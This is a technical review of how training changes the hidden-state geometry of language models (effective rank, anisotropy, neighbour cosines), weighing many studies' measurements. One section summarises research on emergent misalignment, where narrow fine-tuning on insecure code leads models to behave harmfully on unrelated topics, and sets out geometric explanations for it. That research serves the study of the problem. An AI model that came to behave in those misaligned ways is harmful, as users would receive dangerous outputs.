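The training objective usually predicts whether a text encoder's vectors will spread out or crowd together. Generative models are less predictable because their losses act only on output probabilities, and many arrangements of the hidden states give the same probabilities. No published study seems to report nearest-neighbour cosine or first-component share before and after narrow fine-tuning of a recent generative model. The most useful indirect evidence comes from measurements of effective rank during broad post-training and of how far narrow training moves hidden states.

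### Effective rank during pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia models, computing it from the final-layer state of the last token in each of 15,000 web texts. The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank changed in three phases. It dropped sharply while the learning rate was still rising, and models from this phase mostly produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold. In the last phase, variance concentrated on the leading directions again and effective rank fell. The pattern held in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, effective rank grew and fell again late in training.

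The phases corresponded to different skills. Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an n-gram model, which predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed the same run of words in the training data. Agreement peaked towards the end of the growth phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly while effective rank was falling, so a fall in effective rank is not by itself a sign of damage.

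A small linear model went through the same three phases when some tokens were more frequent than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens. Each singular value grew at a rate proportional to its size, so the largest grew fastest. When either condition was missing, effective rank kept rising. Real language models meet both conditions, but a model this simple can only show that these conditions could cause the phases.

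Li and colleagues also tested how much the leading directions matter. Deleting the top ten from Pythia-1B's representations barely changed its accuracy on SciQ science questions, which went from 84% to 85%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 23%, about the level of guessing. Much of what the model needs at its last layer therefore lies outside the first component, so the first-component share doesn't directly measure changes to it.

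### Supervised, preference and reinforcement training

To study post-training, Li and colleagues used Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 in three stages. Effective rank rose throughout supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell throughout reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

They explain the rise during preference training by noting that its loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example. The resemblance is limited because a contrastive encoder loss acts directly on hidden vectors. Preference training doesn't, so it can favour one response to a prompt without moving different prompts apart.

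Li and colleagues link higher effective rank to a loss of robustness. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Checkpoints with more pretraining had higher effective rank and fitted new dialogues from the same source better, but their loss on AlpacaFarm, a different instruction dataset, levelled off or got slightly worse. The dialogue-tuned models' win rate against versions tuned on AlpacaFarm fell from 14% to 9%. However, the experiment varied the length of pretraining, which changes many things besides effective rank that could make a model more sensitive to its fine-tuning data.

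Reinforcement learning seemed to reduce the variety of the model's answers. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning than before it. With 256 attempts, the model did better before reinforcement learning.

Such a reversal can happen whenever training favours answers the model already finds fairly often. Suppose training raises the success rate per attempt from 5% to 20% on half the problems and lowers it from 1% to 0.1% on the rest. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts rises from 35% to 49%, but the share solved within 256 falls from 96% to 61%. Li and colleagues suggest that higher effective rank helps a model search. The reversal in this example occurs without that assumption, and we can't tell from one training run which explanation is right.

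### How far broad post-training resembles narrow training

Tülu's supervised stage covers many kinds of request, so it is closer to chat-tuning than to training on one task. Its reinforcement stage is narrower because it only uses requests whose answers a program can check. Each stage started from the result of the one before, so the effect of the objective is hard to separate from the effects of the data and the order. Jha and colleagues found that supervised training alters large-activation channels more than reinforcement learning does. This is further reason to expect the objective to matter, but it doesn't show whether narrow supervised training would raise effective rank too.

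In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), reinforcement learning on a much narrower task also lowered effective rank. Two Qwen3 base models read streams of letters from an artificial random process and were rewarded for naming the class of the next letter, and effective rank fell in every run. The paper also compared three released Qwen models with their base versions. Effective rank in the later half of the network was 12% to 19% lower after post-training, but probes could recover the state of the random process about as well as before, so a drop in effective rank does not necessarily mean that the model has lost that information.

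The main evidence on narrow supervised training contradicts the rise in Tülu. In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on general instructions, then maths, then code, then refusing unsafe requests. After each stage, they measured hidden states on the same 12,000 texts, balanced across six kinds of content. In the table below, effective rank is a fraction of its maximum, anisotropy is an average cosine, and the last column is the score after brief training on an unfamiliar task.

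| Checkpoint | Effective rank | Anisotropy | Score on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 0.08 | 71.0 |
| After general instructions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 69.4 |
| After maths | 0.66 | 0.13 | 66.8 |
| After code | 0.63 | 0.15 | 64.9 |
| After refusal training | 0.58 | 0.19 | 60.7 |

These figures call for caution because the table gives only one value per stage, without error bars, for an unnamed model family. An effective rank of 0.74 is also surprisingly high. In a model with 1,536 dimensions, it would require the first component to have no more than about 8% of the variance, with the rest spread almost evenly. The middle layers of real models usually have a much lower effective rank unless the researcher leaves out first tokens.

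If the figures are right, the probe sets may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used general web text, while Liu, Chen and colleagues used a mixture that included the training domains. Training that moves maths texts away from other texts lowers effective rank on such a mixture, even if the texts within each group stay in the same positions relative to one another.

### The shift that narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

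The best evidence on narrow training itself comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Its 33 models ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on bad advice, six had been trained to play a word-guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

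As described in the background section, the researchers averaged the change that fine-tuning made to hidden states on unrelated text. They used 10,000 samples, the middle layer and the first five token positions, with a separate average for each position. They gave these averages to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. The agent could ask the models five questions, and it identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 questions but no averages identified it in 39%.

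The proposed cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on all of them, so training does little to make the push selective. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned hidden state's component along the average-difference direction with the original model's and left the rest unchanged. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. On ordinary text, it fell in the Qwen3 and Llama models, which suggests the shift had been making their predictions worse there. In Gemma 3 it rose slightly, but it also rose after comparable changes along other directions.

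Adding only 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 fine-tuning documents substantially reduced the shift, and in Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the baseline level. However, the model also learned the false facts less well. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Domain training on more realistic data left a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning did, and ordinary chat-tuning left little or none, so studying Tülu's post-training probably wouldn't reveal much about this effect.

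However, the average shift can be interpretable even when individual texts move in quite different ways, because averaging over 10,000 texts can reveal a small common component. The shift was also generally less informative at later positions. Its effect on anisotropy depends more on its length and its angle to the old mean than on whether an agent can interpret it.

### What the shift does to the two diagnostics

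Suppose the hidden states have 768 dimensions, each with variance 1, and a mean vector whose squared length is also 768, as in the measurement section. Fine-tuning then adds the same shift, half as long as the old mean, to the hidden state of every text. The table gives results for 10,000 vectors, except for the variance share, which is the value for an unlimited sample.

| Direction of the shift | Mean pairwise cosine | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Centred first-component share | Cosine with the same vector before training |
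|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.13% | 1.00 |
| Along the old mean | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.13% | 0.98 |
| Perpendicular to it | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.13% | 0.94 |
| Against it | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.13% | 0.95 |

The same amount of movement can make the set look much more or much less crowded. The centred first-component share does not change in any of these cases, so anyone who reported only that share would conclude that nothing had happened.

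If a shift of the same length affects only maths texts, the centred share changes only on a mixed probe set, as with the legal texts in the measurement section. If maths makes up half of the texts, the share rises to 6%. If it makes up a sixth, as in a balanced set of six domains, the share rises to 3.5% and effective rank falls by 8%, from 768 to 708. Liu, Chen and colleagues report a drop of about the same size after maths training, from 0.71 to 0.66.

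Real training probably moves every text a little and in-domain texts more. The variance this adds to a mixed probe set depends on the difference between the two shifts. If ordinary texts move almost as far as in-domain ones, and in the same direction, first-component variance will hardly change even in the mixed set. So we can't say whether narrow fine-tuning raises or lowers anisotropy without specifying the probe set.

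Training can also change how the embeddings of in-domain texts are arranged. A generative model that learns to output one of two labels may separate its hidden states by label, much as a classifier does. *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models* (2019) found that the first component's share of variance in the encoder BERT grew by a quarter after training on film reviews. That share could also grow in a generative model on an in-domain probe set, especially at the token just before the answer.

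Some effects of fine-tuning are too small to show up in either diagnostic. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on one dataset and then on another, and a linear probe on the hidden states could then distinguish test examples from the two datasets. The first component explained less than 7% of the variance, and the two groups overlapped completely along the top two components. The average similarity between hidden states from different datasets was usually higher than the average similarity within the more recent dataset. The hidden states encoded the training order, but in low-variance directions.

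Low-rank adapters placed only inside a model's layers leave its embedding table unchanged. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) used such adapters to train small models to prefer one word over a near-synonym, such as "longing" over "yearning". A score combining the models' predictions with the table's geometry still jumped suddenly for some word pairs. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni conclude that the jumps came from the softmax, since the table had not changed.

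### Cosines between old and new hidden states

A common way to measure the effect of fine-tuning is to compare each hidden state before and after it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) does this for Gemma 3 1B, trained separately on four narrow tasks. It also compares the features that a sparse autoencoder built for the original model, with 262,144 features, extracts from those hidden states.

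| Training task | Hidden states, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The hidden states keep a cosine of at least 0.96 with their earlier versions, but their features diverge a good deal. Chopra takes this to mean that fine-tuning changes narrow parts of the representation that raw cosine can't detect.

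A shared offset could account for much of the gap. If the offset makes up 90% of the squared length and doesn't change, a total cosine of 0.96 means the remaining parts have a cosine of only 0.6. If it makes up 98%, the total cosine would be 0.98 even if fine-tuning replaced everything else with unrelated content. An offset this large is plausible here, because *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* reports an anisotropy score of 0.982, presumably a mean cosine, for the same instruction-tuned Gemma model on emotional passages at another layer. If layer 22 is similar, a cosine of 0.96 would mean that a token's hidden state has moved further from its old direction than two unrelated texts usually are from each other.

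The autoencoder subtracts a learned constant from each hidden state before finding its features, which should remove some of the offset. It also sets any feature below a threshold to zero, so a small change can switch a feature off. The low feature cosines are therefore good evidence that the hidden states changed, but they may exaggerate the amount. Adding random changes of the same length to the original hidden states would show how far the features diverge without any learning.

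Chopra also computed the principal components of the change after subtracting its average. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance of the change, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest reported figure was 33%. These are shares of the variance of the change, not of the representation, so a change along one direction can still be tiny compared with the variance already there. If the first token's hidden state has a very large norm in this model, a small relative change to it could also dominate the calculation.

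In a small informal experiment, fine-tuning GPT-2 on labelled film reviews raised its accuracy on 200 test reviews from 45.5% to 96%. Its final hidden states after fine-tuning had an average cosine of about −0.62 with their earlier versions. This doesn't show whether the states became more or less crowded. For example, reversing every vector in a set would give a cosine of −1 with the old versions without changing the cosines within the set or the first component's share of the variance.

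### Why stable weight spectra are weak evidence

Several researchers have compared model weights before and after post-training and found that the singular values barely change. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, examined 12 post-training sequences in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The cosine between the old and new lists of singular values was above 0.9999 at every stage.

They also split each weight update into a part that rescales the original singular values and parts that change how input and output directions connect. Leaving out the rescaling lowered maths benchmark scores by at most 4.3 points in 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had helped. The exception, a small model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points and often changed course repeatedly without reaching an answer.

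Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, found the same stability in a clearly narrow case. They trained Llama and Qwen models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test of generalisation. The Llama model's score on that test peaked at 17.5%, fell to 9.0% as supervised training continued, and recovered to 15.4% with reinforcement learning. The singular values hardly changed, but the singular vectors rotated considerably.

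Training can change the shape of the embeddings without changing the singular values of the weights. Suppose a layer's weights have singular values of 3 and 1, and its input vectors have variances of 9 and 1 along two axes. If the weights stretch the first axis by 3, the outputs have variances of 81 and 1, and the first component's share of the variance is 99%. If training rotates the weights so that they stretch the second axis instead, the singular values stay the same, but the output variances become 9 and 9, and the share falls to 50%.

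Overall similarity between weights has the same weakness. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports cosines of 0.9975 to 0.9998 between medical models and the models they started from, and concludes that fine-tuning only marginally changes the representation space. But a cosine of 0.9975 corresponds to a change about 7% as large as the weights, which may be enough to alter the hidden states.

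*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) provides the most useful control, a random update of the same size as the one from post-training. Post-training changed the effective rank of Qwen3-0.6B's weights by 0.13%. The random update changed it by only 0.5% but reduced accuracy on school maths problems from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. Stable effective rank in the weights therefore can't distinguish a useful update from a ruinous one, and it is even weaker evidence about anisotropy in the hidden states.

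### What geometry explains about emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning sometimes causes harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects, as Betley and colleagues found with insecure code. Geometry offers a partial explanation, but it concerns the angles between particular features. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, start from the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. If training moves a hidden state by an amount $\eta$ along a unit feature direction $f$, its component along another unit direction $g$ changes by

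$$\eta\, f\cdot g .$$

If two features have a cosine of 0.3, training that strengthens the first also strengthens the second by 30% as much, even though the training data doesn't target the second. Minegishi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss models to find features linked to harmful behaviour and features linked to the training data that causes it. The harmful features were closer to these data features than to features from data that doesn't cause misalignment. Removing the training examples nearest to the harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random did.

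*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) gives a somewhat different explanation, in which training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training. It identifies a direction that both insecure code and misaligned answers activate. Both explanations could be right, since a direction involved in safety training might be one of the neighbours that narrow training disturbs.

Neither explanation involves overall crowding. Ten thousand features form about 50 million pairs, so a few hundred dangerously close pairs would hardly affect the average cosine. These cosines are also between feature directions, whereas nearest-neighbour cosine compares the hidden states of different texts. A harmful shift and a harmless one would change each diagnostic by the same amount if they affected the same texts and had the same length and angles to the existing vectors. Neither diagnostic can therefore test for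 emergent misalignment.

### The missing comparison

*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* comes closest to the experiment that would settle the main question. It reports both diagnostics before and after fine-tuning, and nearest-neighbour cosine fell from 0.974 to 0.655. But the model is an encoder and the fine-tuning was contrastive, so a fall is expected. *Shared Emotion Geometry* compares base and instruction-tuned generative models from six families. Anisotropy fell from 0.997 to 0.982 in Gemma-3 1B and hardly changed in the other five, but the post-training was broad, and the probe set contained only emotional passages.

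A proper comparison would fine-tune one copy of a recent model on a narrow dataset, such as medical advice, and another on the same number of tokens of varied instructions. The second copy would show whether a change came from narrow data or from further training of any kind. A third copy could be trained on the medical data mixed with ordinary text, which weakens the shared shift. Each version needs several random seeds, perhaps five, because a small change in either diagnostic could be an accident of one run. A random weight update of matching size would show how much the diagnostics change when the model learns nothing.

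The researchers would then measure every model on three fixed probe sets: medical texts, general texts, and equal parts of both. About 10,000 texts in each would keep sampling noise low. Different kinds of change should leave different patterns, at least if no dominant direction already exists:

| What training does | Medical texts | General texts | Mixed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves all texts by the same amount | Uncentred cosines change, share doesn't | Same | Same |
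| Moves only medical texts | Uncentred cosines change, share doesn't | No change | Share rises |
| Separates medical texts into a few groups | Centred nearest-neighbour cosine and share rise | No change | Smaller rise in both |

Real models usually do have a dominant direction, so the choice of layer and tokens needs care. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured a first-component share of 93% at layer 4, 64% at layer 11 and 6% after the final normalisation. Three untrained versions of the model stayed at about 5% or below throughout. A change of a few percentage points would be easy to miss at layer 4 but obvious after the final normalisation. The researchers should therefore report at least one middle layer and the normalised output, with and without first tokens. Separating the results by token position would also help, because the shift from narrow training is easiest to read in the first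 few positions, but massive activations are also most likely to hide it there.

Finally, they should report the length of the average shift and its angle to the old mean. Both numbers take almost no computation and would show whether a change in nearest-neighbour cosine came from the shared offset or from a rearrangement of the texts around it.

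## Do the diagnostics predict how good a representation is?

Suppose the comparison just described found that narrow fine-tuning had raised both nearest-neighbour cosine and the first-component share. Whether that is bad depends on what the representation is meant to be used for.

### Four meanings of "good"

A representation can be good in at least four ways. The model may predict text well, as measured by a low language-modelling loss. A probe, usually a simple classifier trained on the frozen vectors, may recover a particular kind of information from them. Cosines between the vectors may rank texts usefully, so that a search for "cheap flights" finds pages about air fares before pages about cheap hotels. Finally, these three qualities may hold on text unlike the training data.

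These can come apart. Like the rescaled coordinates in earlier sections, embeddings multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$ lose nothing that a linear probe can read. If a probe with weights $w$ scored each embedding $z$ before, one with weights $A^{-\top}w$ gives the same scores afterwards:

$$(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Az)=w\cdot z.$$

But $A$ might stretch the vectors until one direction has 90% of the variance, or give every direction equal variance, as whitening does. Both diagnostics can change a great deal while this kind of quality stays the same.

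Another reason for caution is that random vectors have excellent values on both diagnostics, if crowding counts as a defect, even though they contain no information about any text. Ten thousand random vectors in 768 dimensions have a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.15, and their first component explains about 0.2% of the variance.

### A test on 108 small language models

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* is probably the most thorough test of whether geometry predicts a language model's quality. The researchers trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They trained each of six model sizes in 18 ways, varying the batch size (the amount of text per update), weight decay (a steady pull on the weights towards zero), learning rate and amount of data. They did not measure nearest-neighbour cosine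 or the first-component share. The table gives rank correlations between the measures they used and the loss on text like the training data. A negative value means that models with higher scores tended to have lower loss.

| Measure | Raw correlation with loss | Controlling for training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Output table, effective rank | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Output table, mean pairwise cosine | 0.60 | −0.17 |
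| Output table, partition-function score | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Final hidden states, effective rank | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| Final hidden states, mean pairwise cosine | 0.39 | −0.03 |

Most of the raw correlations shrink to nearly zero in the last column, where only the −0.28 is statistically significant. The 0.77 is more likely to reflect model size than any harm from spreading hidden states out. The study divides effective rank by its maximum, and the smallest models have only 64 dimensions, so they probably score high on this measure while predicting text badly. Adjusting for size and amount of data reduced the 0.77 to −0.01.

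The controlled values are imprecise. Another analysis in the same paper gives −0.26 instead of −0.13 for the output table's effective rank. Still, adding any one of these measures to a prediction based on size, compute and data explained at most 3% more of the variance in loss.

Training settings affected geometry and loss in different ways. As batch size grew, the output table's effective rank rose, while loss fell and then rose. Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank, but it made the smallest models worse, while moderate amounts improved the larger ones. Ending training with the learning rate at 10% of its peak, instead of close to zero, raised both effective rank and loss. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss of about 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum.

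More training data seemed to improve both. But the runs with 128 billion tokens also used larger batches than those with 8 billion (512 versus 32), which may account for the rise in effective rank.

Part of the mismatch comes from the measures themselves. Most of these models have an untied output table. An offset shared by all the rows of that table doesn't affect predictions, but it raises mean pairwise cosine and can lower effective rank if the table isn't centred first. Tying the input and output tables raised effective rank at every size tested, but loss rose from 6.68 to 6.78 in the 4-million-parameter model and fell from 4.62 to 4.59 in the 75-million-parameter model.

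### Fine-tuning, forgetting and quantisation

To test robustness, the same study measured the models' loss on programming languages. Loss on ordinary text predicted this closely, and better than effective rank did. When the researchers fine-tuned them on Python code or mathematical web pages, no measure consistently predicted how well the models learned.

The results for forgetting were even less consistent. Models whose hidden states had started with a higher mean pairwise cosine did worse on the original kind of text after fine-tuning on Python (correlation 0.27, with controls) but better after fine-tuning on mathematics (−0.27), and both correlations were statistically significant. The models with the weakest weight decay, whose output tables showed the most dimensional collapse, tended to do best on the original text after fine-tuning.

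Low effective rank was a more useful warning for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Some of the 4-million-parameter models had a very low effective rank but did well until the researchers quantised them, and then their loss rose sharply. Even here, the correlation was only about −0.2 after controlling for training settings.

The study also weakens earlier researchers' claim that low effective rank causes some small Pythia models to get worse late in pretraining. A new model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, apart from the arrangement of its attention layers, did not get worse. A version trained with small batches did not get worse either, even though its effective rank fell a long way, so low effective rank is not enough to cause the decline.

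The main limitation is that the models tested were small, while widely used models have billions of parameters. With controls, the correlation between effective rank and loss was 0.02 in the 4-million-parameter models, about −0.25 in those with 16 to 40 million, and −0.48 in those with 75 million. Only the last correlation is statistically significant, and each is based on 18 models. If the trend is real, effective rank might be a better predictor in large models.

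### What large models' input tables add

*Kronecker Embeddings* compares much larger models, but only by the geometry of their input tables. Its two measures of a shared offset disagree.

| Model, smallest first | Mean pairwise cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
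| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The length of the mean vector depends on the scale of the whole embedding table, so the paper seems to be mistaken in taking GPT-OSS-120B's long mean vector as a sign of extreme anisotropy. The model's mean pairwise cosine of 0.05 implies that the mean is only about $\sqrt{0.05}=0.22$ times as long as a typical row, if the rows have similar lengths. The rows would then be about 100 units long and fairly well spread. SmolLM2 has the strongest offset of the six models, with a ratio of about 0.67.

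Mean pairwise cosine does not reliably predict quality here either. The smallest model has the highest value and the largest has the lowest, but the values for the two models with about a billion parameters differ by a factor of two, and Qwen3-32B has a lower value than the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

The same paper tests whether a low loss requires meaningful neighbours in the input table. It replaces the learned table of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with a fixed encoding of each token's spelling, followed by one trained projection. This makes "compute" and "commute" close neighbours. Over three seeds, the average validation loss was 3.295, compared with 3.378 for the ordinary model. Part of the gain may come from the new model's separate output table, since the ordinary model used the same table for input and output. Even so, the later layers evidently worked with neighbours that share little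 besides spelling. A high nearest-neighbour cosine caused by spelling variants is therefore weak evidence of a problem.

### When cosine is the wrong tool

Parupudi studied the narrower question of how much other ways of comparing the same vectors improve on cosine. Across the nineteen encoders, the improvement had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of variance in the "most dominant dimension", which is a single coordinate rather than a principal component. The corresponding linear correlation was 0.95, close to the 0.94 already given for the first-component share, so using the coordinate instead of the component made little difference for these encoders.

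Mean pairwise cosine was a weaker predictor, with a linear correlation of 0.69. The table shows why for some of the encoders, and its last column gives the gain in rank correlation with the correct labels from replacing cosine with the best alternative.

| Encoder | Largest single-coordinate share | Mean pairwise cosine | Gain over cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.1% | 0.996 | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0% | 0.572 | 0.067 |
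| ELECTRA | 10.1% | 0.907 | 0.060 |
| RoBERTa | 8.4% | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.5% | 0.415 | 0.004 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.4% | 0.051 | −0.001 |

Qwen2.5-7B has a much lower mean pairwise cosine than RoBERTa but gains slightly more from switching to a measure other than cosine. E5-large has a mean pairwise cosine of 0.70 and a largest coordinate share of only 0.2%, which puts it in a group of ten encoders that gained 0.001 on average from the switch. This fits the earlier point that a constant offset hardly changes the order of the cosines, while a direction with high variance does change it.

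The relationship seems robust for such a small sample. The rank correlation was 0.88 among the nine encoders with a dominant coordinate, and 0.91 after averaging related encoders into eleven families. Choosing the best alternative separately for each encoder and dataset favours the alternatives a little. But a single fixed method, comparing the rank order of coordinates, gave almost all of the gain in the nine encoders (0.053 out of 0.055).

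Deleting the leading principal components was more effective than replacing cosine. In the nine encoders, deleting one component raised cosine's average correlation with the labels from 0.32 to 0.36, and deleting ten raised it to 0.42. Switching to the best alternative without deleting anything gave about 0.38. The other ten encoders averaged 0.602, so deleting ten components closed only about a third of the gap. Most of the rest probably reflects the similarity training that nearly all of those ten encoders had received.

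These results fit the negative findings on language models. Parupudi compared two ways of using the same vectors, so most differences in model quality cancel out. The 108-model study compared whole networks, which learn their own weights for every direction and don't need to compare their hidden states by cosine. Qwen2.5-7B is a far more capable language model than the 22-million-parameter MiniLM encoder in the same sample, yet its raw vectors are much less suitable for cosine. The first-component share can therefore be a good test of whether to trust cosine even when it is a poor test of model quality.

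### Lower cosines don't guarantee better search

*Spread-Out Regularization in Matryoshka Text Embeddings*, by Zhou and Bach, tests whether training that spreads vectors out improves search, as one might expect if a dominant direction spoils cosine. They trained ModernBERT, a 149-million-parameter encoder, for search with and without a penalty on the squared cosines between different queries and between different passages. The first 64, 128, 256 or 512 coordinates of their "Matryoshka" embeddings also work as shorter embeddings.

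Applying equal penalties at every length improved one use of cosine and slightly worsened another. The average search score for the full vectors rose from 31.6 to 33.8, but accuracy at judging whether pairs of texts match fell from 73.5 to 72.1.

The results for search also depended on query length. Each cell in this table gives the average absolute cosine between different queries, followed by the search score.

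| Query length | No penalty | Equal penalties | Stronger penalties on shorter vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 tokens | 0.318; 31.0 | 0.293; 33.3 | 0.295; 32.7 |
| 100 to 300 tokens | 0.161; 66.8 | 0.174; 65.5 | 0.142; 66.1 |
| Over 300 tokens | 0.165; 63.5 | 0.182; 62.3 | 0.156; 62.0 |

For short queries, cosines fell and search improved. For longer queries, equal penalties raised the cosines and search got worse. Both results fit the idea that crowding is harmful, but the last column contradicts it, because the cosines of longer queries fell there and search still got worse. Zhou and Bach suggest that too much spreading can interfere with matching queries to the right passages. They used one encoder and one training set and give no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

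### Variance is not information

Even if cosine is the wrong measure, a probe or a later layer may still be able to use the information in the vectors. *Fresh in memory*, a study of training order, shows that such information can need very little variance. It fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six successive sets of questions about famous people, with each person's name replaced by a made-up one. A linear probe then distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probe had not been trained on.

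The model could also use this information. In a version with two sets, further fine-tuning trained it to identify which set a name came from, with 80% accuracy on names not used in that fine-tuning.

The mean cosines in the two-set version allow a rough estimate of the signal's size. At the last token of the question, the mean cosine was 0.5158 within the older set, 0.4129 within the newer set and 0.4574 between them. For large sets of unit-length vectors, these are also the inner products of the two set means, so the squared distance between the means is

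$$0.5158+0.4129-2\times0.4574=0.0139.$$

If the sets are equally large, the difference between them adds a quarter of this, or 0.0035, to the variance. The total variance of the unit-length vectors is about 0.54, so the difference in the sets' positions accounts for only about 0.6% of it.

A classifier can work with so little because it depends on the gap between groups relative to the noise in the same direction. Say that two equally common groups are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ along some direction, and their means are $\Delta$ apart. A threshold halfway between the means is then correct with probability

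$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 90% requires $\Delta$ to be about $2.56s$, which makes the variance along the direction $s^2+\Delta^2/4$, or about $2.6s^2$. If $s^2$ is 0.01% of the total variance, this direction has only 0.026% of the total and still gives 90% accuracy.

High-variance directions can also matter less than expected. When Li and colleagues deleted the top ten directions from Pythia-1B, its accuracy on science questions barely changed. Narrow fine-tuning could therefore add or erase something important without visibly changing the first-component share.

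### Do the right texts stay close?

Nearest-neighbour cosine shows how close the nearest text is, but not whether it is a sensible neighbour. Neighbour overlap tests this more directly. It compares two lists of nearest neighbours, $A$ and $B$, usually by the Jaccard overlap

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two lists of ten that share five items have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. Random lists drawn from 5,000 texts would share 0.02 items on average, so the overlap expected by chance is close to zero. With 80 texts, they would share more than one item on average.

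Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) applied this to 25 embedding models in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*. They took pairs of related texts, such as a sentence and its translation, and measured how much the neighbours of one text corresponded to the neighbours of the other. They then compared each model's neighbour overlap with its scores on standard benchmarks.

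| Task | Pairs | Rank correlation between overlap and score |
|---|---|---|
| Finding translations, ten languages | English and another language | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Answering web questions, twelve languages | Question and answer | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| Answering web questions, English | Question and answer | 0.62 |
| Answering science questions, English | Question and answer | 0.89 |
| Judging summaries, English | Document and summary | 0.64 |
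| Recognising contradictions, four languages | Statement and contradiction | −0.23 to 0.39 |

Many of these correlations are high, but so were some of the raw ones in the 108-model study, and those nearly vanished after the researchers controlled for training settings. Myntti and colleagues report only raw correlations. Some of the 25 models are English-only, and a model that doesn't know Finnish will probably place Finnish sentences haphazardly and also fail to find Finnish translations. The highest correlations may therefore partly reflect which languages a model knows. The lower correlation for English web questions fits this explanation, although the 0.89 for English science questions shows that language knowledge can't explain all of the high correlations. Another reason for caution is that overlap is closely related to the search tasks, since both depend on whether matching texts occupy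 corresponding places.

Overlap fails on the benchmark in the last row, which scores models on keeping contradictory statements further apart than statements that follow from each other, so similar neighbourhoods are little help. Overlap also can't be measured without paired texts, which excludes most classification and clustering tasks.

Another version of neighbour overlap compares each text's neighbours before and after training. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used it on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator. Several safety methods apply narrow fine-tuning to this encoder so that requests for sexual images no longer work. Yousaf and colleagues tested how well the fine-tuned models followed harmless prompts, using automatic questions about each image, such as how many dogs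 it contained.

They also measured spread, the average squared distance of the unit-length prompt vectors from their mean. For unit-length vectors this equals $1-\|\bar z\|^2$, which is almost exactly one minus the mean pairwise cosine. Spread therefore measures how narrow the cone is and doesn't depend on how the variance is divided among directions. A safety method called DES reduced spread to 80% of its original value, which would raise a mean pairwise cosine of 0.5, for example, to 0.6.

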